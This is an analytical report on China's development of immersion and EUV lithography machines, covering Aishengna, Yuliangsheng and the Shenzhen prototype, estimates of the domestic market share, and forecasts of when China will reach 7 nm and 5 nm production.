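Immersion machines matter most for China's advanced chips because, with multipatterning, they can produce chips at 7 nm and beyond. SMEE has been linked for years to the SSA800, a machine for the 28 nm node. In late 2023 one of its shareholders said that SMEE had developed such a machine, then retracted the statement.

A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, an online forum discussion, claims that the SSA800 passed a government acceptance test in July 2025 and reached full mass production in January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that no factory has ever deployed it. In a November presentation, SMEE described itself as a maker of dry machines and did not mention immersion, which also counts against the claim.

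The evidence is better for a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing it and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, but nobody has confirmed this officially.

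In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed source. Aishengna has no website and did not respond to questions.

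Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. Potkin's source said it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed equipment maker SiCarrier. Aishengna's machine was therefore probably developed from the one SMIC began testing in 2025, although neither company has said so.

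Aishengna's planned output of five machines in 2026 is small for "mass production." It is less than 4% of the 131 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2025. Aishengna's 20 machines in 2027 would be about 12% of the 170 that ASML plans for that year, and each would probably print fewer wafers than an ASML machine.

Aishengna has published no throughput or overlay figures. ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers per hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. Reports that the Chinese machine prints "28 nm" in a single exposure refer to the node, not the width of the lines. Overlay is especially important for 7 nm chips because they need multipatterning, so a machine that does well at 28 nm could still produce very few working 7 nm chips.

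It is not clear how many machines have reached customers. Potkin wrote on 28 July that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive them later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five and that factory testing had begun. Both accounts could be partly right if the five include earlier test machines. No test results appear to be public, so there is still no evidence that the machines can make chips at an acceptable yield.

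How much the machines depend on foreign parts is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays have held 2026 output to about five machines. Its earlier article on Aishengna said outsiders did not know what Japanese equipment, if any, the machines contained. The light source is a likely weak point. Three foreign companies, Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, hold more than 80% of the market for ArF lasers. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype ArF laser, but designed it for 90 nm and 65 nm machines.

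A factory using an entirely Chinese lithography machine would still depend on Japanese suppliers. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market in 2022 for the tools that coat wafers with resist and develop them after exposure. Shenyang Kingsemi, a Chinese competitor, has reached the 28 nm node. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for ArF immersion. Japan could therefore seriously damage China's immersion programme if it adopted the MATCH Act's controls and applied them to parts and materials as well as finished machines.

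Chinese chipmakers may still want Aishengna's machines. CXMT has no access to EUV and relies on immersion multipatterning for its newest memory chips. It expected to process about 350,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. Even a slow machine is useful to a company growing that fast, and it provides some protection if ASML can no longer sell or service its own.

### The EUV programme

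Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 3,000 researchers work on the wider programme, with Huawei coordinating it and SMEE responsible for assembling the system.

Reuters found that former ASML engineers helped reverse-engineer the prototype's technology, and that the team used parts from older, second-hand ASML machines and components from Nikon and Canon. Parts obtained this way can supply one prototype, but a production line would need a steady supply of identical parts. The mirrors, which Zeiss makes only for ASML, are probably the hardest to obtain. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

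Other Chinese groups are working on the light source. One team, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, fires a laser at tin, as ASML does, but uses a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide one. Its source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at roughly 5.5%. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology makes its plasma with an electric discharge that a laser helps to trigger. Its source has reached about 100 W, compared with roughly 600 W for ASML's. The gap could be larger if Harbin measured its light at the plasma rather than after the collector, where ASML measures.

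In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV source with a reported power of 15 W. The company said 90% of its components were Chinese and it would bring the source to market within three to five years (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). If throughput fell in proportion to power, ASML's newest standard machine would print about six wafers per hour instead of 230 with a 15 W source.

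Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that such announcements might be meant to persuade the US and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results and attract more money. Neither motive would mean the prototype is fake. A weak light source can help test mirrors and resists, but it is far from being a machine that prints chips.

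Tsinghua University is pursuing a different method, called steady-state microbunching. Electrons circulate in a ring while a laser gathers them into bunches so short that the light waves the electrons emit reinforce one another. This could produce far more power than electrons radiating independently, and one ring, 100 to 150 metres around, might supply several lithography machines. It remains an academic project and, like xLight's accelerator, would replace only the light source.

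### Why the domestic share ranges from 1% to 18%

Estimates of the domestic share of lithography equipment in Chinese factories range from about 1% to 18%. The higher figure comes from China's semiconductor industry association and covers purchases in 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that most of this domestic equipment is for packaging or older chips. The same association puts the domestic share at 35% for all chipmaking equipment and above 40% for etching and thin-film deposition.

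The 18% cannot plausibly be a share of spending on machines that print chips. ASML sold China about €8.9 billion of machines in 2024, and 2025 was probably not far below that. Chinese companies would have needed nearly €2 billion in revenue to hold 18% of such a market, even if Nikon and Canon had sold nothing there. That is well over 100 machines a year at the price in SMEE's KrF contract. SMEE had only 4% of the world market even in i-line in 2024, so sales on that scale are very unlikely.

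A share of 1% fits the other evidence much better. It would be about €90 million, or six KrF machines at the contract price. The association's figure makes more sense if it counts machines instead of money, or includes a wide range of packaging equipment. Packaging machines are much cheaper than scanners, so a company can supply many of them and still receive little of the total spending. For front-end lithography, which prints the chips themselves, the true share by value is probably close to the bottom of the range.

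Chinese machines' market share may rise even if they improve slowly. Since the end of 2025, China has required new factory capacity to get at least half its equipment from domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware expects this to guarantee customers for the new immersion machines. But if the rule applies to a factory's equipment as a whole, chipmakers could meet much of it with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and keep buying lithography machines from ASML for as long as they can.

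## Estimates of how far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag in lithography range from about two years to more than 20, largely because they measure different things. Some count the years since ASML first had a machine like China's best one. Others estimate how long it will be until Chinese machines make chips at scale. Still others compare how many machines each side builds per year.

### Three ways to measure the lag

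These measures can differ widely, as they do for the Yuliangsheng immersion machine that SMIC began testing in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, puts it level with ASML's machines of 2007, a lag of 18 years. The same forecast predicts that Chinese immersion machines will make 7 nm chips at scale in the mid-2030s, less than a decade from now. The wait is shorter than the lag because China only has to match what TSMC was doing with ASML's immersion machines in 2018, when it was making 7 nm chips, and doesn't have to catch up with ASML's machines of the 2030s.

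Annual output is a third measure of the gap. China makes no EUV machines. Aishengna plans to build five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If it does, the ratio of ASML's output to Aishengna's will fall from 26 to 8.5, but the difference will grow from 125 machines a year to 150.

Goldman Sachs's estimate that China is 20 years behind is backward-looking. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* defends it by noting that the best machine on SMEE's website, the dry SSA600, resembles ASML models from the early 2000s. The comparison fairly measures what SMEE was advertising, but it leaves out China's immersion prototypes.

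ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. His estimate was for chipmaking, where China is closer to the frontier than in lithography equipment because SMIC uses ASML's immersion machines. SMIC's most advanced node with a viable yield is 7 nm, which TSMC reached eight years ago.

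### The June 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, wrote its lithography forecast with The Substrate, a publication (not the start-up Substrate). The forecast's first milestone is large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and its second is large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or below. A prototype that makes a few working chips would not meet either milestone.

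The group uses two methods for each milestone. In the industry-level method, it takes the time the global industry needed to bring a technology into commercial production and adds it to the year China started. In the product-level method, it finds the old ASML machine most like China's best current one, then adds the years ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to the milestone.

| Milestone | Method | Start in China | Time the same path took elsewhere | Result |
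|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion | Industry | 2002, founding of SMEE | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion | Industry | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion | Product | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
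| 7 nm immersion | Product | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 23 years, from the EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 2021, start of Huawei's push | 23 years, from the EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2044 |
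| 5 nm EUV | Product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 test machines to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 test machines to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2039 |

The group takes the midpoint of each range as its median. For immersion, the two methods give nearly the same date, 2035 and 2034.5. For EUV, they give 2041 and 2038, and the "late 2030s" in the group's summary better fits 2038, the product-level date. The group calls these dates base rates, meaning starting points that a forecaster should adjust for differences between China and ASML. It discusses those differences at length but doesn't publish adjusted dates.

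### How reliable the method is

For EUV, the method uses the pace of ASML, the only firm that succeeded. Nikon and Canon gave up, and the method doesn't estimate the chance that China will fail too. For immersion, Nikon could have served as a second precedent, but the AI Futures Project left it out because ASML has 98.7% of that market. This is a weak reason, since a small market share doesn't make Nikon's development history less informative.

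ASML's pace also depended on demand. It had little reason to sell a 7 nm-capable machine in 2010, when chipmakers were several nodes away from needing one. SMIC wants one now and already runs a 7 nm process on ASML machines, so it may not need the three years that passed between the NXT:1980Di and TSMC's 7 nm production. That makes 2033 more plausible than 2036.

The start dates are open to dispute. The 2032 result matches SMEE's founding to Nikon's delivery of a research machine in 1988. Counting from ASML's founding in 1984 instead would give 34 years and a result of 2036. Counting the 30 years from 2008, when China launched a second state lithography programme, would give 2038. For EUV, using 2021 rather than 2015 as the start date moves the result by six years. The product-level method avoids this problem but relies on a few news reports about secretive projects, so its match between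 a Chinese prototype and an old ASML machine could easily be wrong by a few years.

China's record roughly tests the assumption that it moves at ASML's pace. ASML went from its first KrF machine in 1991 to dry ArF in 1998 and immersion in 2004. At that pace, China would have followed SMEE's 2011 KrF machine with a commercial dry ArF machine in 2018 and a first immersion machine in 2024. The assumption was badly wrong for dry ArF, since SMEE still has no sustained sales of those machines. For immersion it was off by only about a year, since SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine by 2025.

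### Whether the July 2026 news refuted the forecast

A month after the forecast, The Information's report on Chinese immersion machines sent ASML's shares down more than 7%. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as embarrassing for analysts who "wrote off" China's ambitions, and named the AI Futures Project. But the group's range began in 2032, with the mid-2030s in the middle.

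The forecast also concerns 7 nm production at scale, while the machines in the news are 28 nm-class and few in number. The AI Futures Project had already taken into account that Yuliangsheng hoped to start mass-producing a machine similar to ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009 in 2027. ASML needed six more years to reach the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7 nm chips came three years after that. If the news is taken at face value and the machines built in 2026 already match the NXT:1950i, the product-level results would come one year earlier, in 2032 and 2035 instead of 2033 and 2036.

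There is no sharp distinction between a 28 nm machine and a 7 nm machine, so the forecast is best judged by how factories use the machines. It would be clearly wrong if SMIC were printing the critical layers of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines in large volumes by 2029.

China could also benefit before it reaches the milestone. A chipmaker could use Chinese machines for 28 nm chips and coarse layers, and reserve its ASML machines for the finest layers of 7 nm chips. Output of AI chips could then rise even if no Chinese machine were capable of 7 nm.

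A Tom's Hardware headline two days after the ChinaTechNews article erred in the other direction. It gave 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm, which matches only the latest of the group's four immersion results.

### What other forecasters expect

Analysts at the bank UBS, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, studied Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they found that China's capabilities were similar to ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before EUV mass production. They expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, but not to develop EUV machines within the next decade. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, makes the EUV forecast sound as if it runs only to 2030.

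UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest. Adding UBS's 15 years to 2026 gives 2041 for EUV, within the AI Futures Project's range of 2037 to 2044. UBS's immersion dates are earlier, but they are for building immersion machines in volume, whether or not those machines can make 7 nm chips. UBS's patent evidence is also indirect, because patents show where companies are doing research. Its study covered light sources and lasers but not mirrors, which may be harder to make.

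Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, sounded more optimistic about China in a March 2026 interview. He said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He also expected it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be able to make many. He noted that ASML needed five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production. The same delay after 2030 would put Chinese mass production of EUV machines between 2035 and 2037, close to the early end of the AI Futures Project's range.

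Patel guessed that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, calling the number "a shot in the dark." This forecast is harder to compare because he did not specify a node, and DUV includes KrF machines, which SMEE already sells. But "fully domestic" is a demanding condition, since Aishengna's machines reportedly still use Japanese parts. If all 100 were immersion machines, Aishengna's planned output for 2027 would have to grow by about 71% a year for three years to reach that total.

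Chinese academics and chip industry executives have proposed a schedule less ambitious than Patel's forecast. Their article in China's *Science & Technology Review*, quoted by the AI Futures Project, suggests three goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030: a secure domestic supply chain at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line. Large-scale 7 nm production would then follow in the early 2030s. This schedule fits the early part of the AI Futures Project's range, and it comes from people with an interest in promoting Chinese equipment.

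Langdao Silex's estimate of three to five years is much shorter, but it covers only the light source. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) attributes the estimate to exhibition staff. The company's website lists a low-power source that can run for more than 100 hours. Korean experts who spoke to Jo doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Both estimates could be right, because a machine built around a light source sold in 2030 would still need mirrors, stages and years of factory testing.

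Crowd forecasts depend even more on wording. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts several questions on Chinese lithography, including *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* and *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). In late 2024 the research organisation RAND ran two more through its Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024).

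| What has to happen | Site and date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese factory has a volume production process that uses EUV before 2033 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 87% |
| A Chinese EUV machine is on the market by 2033 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 90% |
| China manufactures EUV lithography equipment domestically | Metaculus, June 2026 | May 2027 |
| A factory anywhere uses a Chinese ArF immersion machine in volume production before 2028 | Metaculus, September 2025 | 80% |
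| A Chinese organisation produces EUV machines that print at least 90 wafers per hour before 2030 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2024 | 45% |
| A Chinese organisation produces immersion machines that print at least 140 wafers per hour before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2024 | 37% |

The May 2027 date does not conflict with 2037. The AI Futures Project points out that the earlier date depends on what counts as a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might be enough.

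The 87% forecast for volume production before 2033 reflects a real disagreement. The question's title does not require the machine to be Chinese-made, but China cannot legally buy one from ASML. China would have about eight years from its 2025 prototype to do what took ASML and its customers 12 to 14, so it would have to move 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast. That is possible, but 87% looks much too confident. The forecasters also consider volume production almost as likely as a machine merely being on the market, which makes little allowance for the years of factory work that delayed ASML.

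RAND's questions excluded research and demonstration machines and required about half the speed of ASML's best models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, so its forecasts are out of date. No public evidence suggests that a Chinese immersion machine reached 140 wafers per hour before 2026. RAND also put the questions to a panel of experts, who were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Only the immersion deadline has passed, so this is weak evidence of which group is better at forecasting EUV.

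### What could make China faster than ASML

Chinese engineers already know which approach to EUV works, so they are less likely to spend years on the wrong design. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin. Chinese engineers can start with tin, though they still have to solve the engineering problems.

Experienced people may help even more. In 2021 CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts, who rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. Sources inside the Shenzhen project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. SMIC also advanced quickly after hiring Liang Mong Song and other engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

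Theft is another way for China to catch up. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML's systems several times, and a former employee took secrets to China, though ASML said the incident was probably not material to its business. Stolen designs can show what a part should look like, but often not how to make thousands of copies to the same accuracy.

Second-hand parts cannot sustain mass production, but they let the Shenzhen team test a complete machine before China's own suppliers are ready. About 100 recent graduates there take components apart and reassemble them, and they receive bonuses when they succeed.

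Chinese state funding removes an obstacle that slowed ASML, whose suppliers needed to expect a profit before they invested. The third phase of China's national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. Demand is also stronger than it was for ASML, which at first sold tens of EUV machines a year, mainly for making smartphone chips. Chinese firms making AI chips could want more than 100 a year.

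AI is the hardest factor to judge because ASML had nothing like it in the 2010s. Coding agents can work on the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and run wafers to find out what fails. ASML can also use AI, and Patel expects Chinese AI companies to have far less computing power than American ones. AI is therefore more likely to bring China's milestones forward than to close the gap with ASML.

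### What could make China slower

ASML's main EUV suppliers, Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, were world leaders before the programme began. Many of China's suppliers come from universities and state institutes with little experience of commercial production. One weak supplier can delay the whole machine, so rapid progress on light sources would not help much if the mirrors were five years late.

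China's dependence on Japanese photoresist could be a problem even after its EUV machines work, because Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resist. Existing export controls on deposition, etching and measuring tools could also make it hard to test an EUV machine on real 5 nm chips.

Chinese factories have been reluctant to try domestic lithography machines because ASML's machines give higher yields and print more wafers. A chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a domestic machine in its factory. Export controls weaken this commercial objection, but Chinese chipmakers still lack the experience of ASML's partners. TSMC earned $122 billion in revenue in 2025, while SMIC earned $8 billion in 2024. SMIC's engineers may find it harder than TSMC's to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step.

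Most of China's advantages are stronger in immersion than in EUV. China has many ASML immersion machines to study, SMIC knows how to make 7 nm chips with them, and Chinese companies are already building their own. Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines therefore seems more likely in the early 2030s than in the late 2030s. For EUV, China has only a prototype built partly from foreign components and no proven supplier of mirrors or resist, so there is less reason to forecast a date earlier than the late 2030s.

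ASML's progress affects how competitive Chinese machines will be when China reaches either milestone, though it does not delay the milestones themselves. By the time China can make 5 nm chips on its own EUV machines, ASML's customers may be using much brighter light sources and a mature generation of High-NA machines. Chinese machines could then supply a protected home market but be too slow to sell elsewhere.
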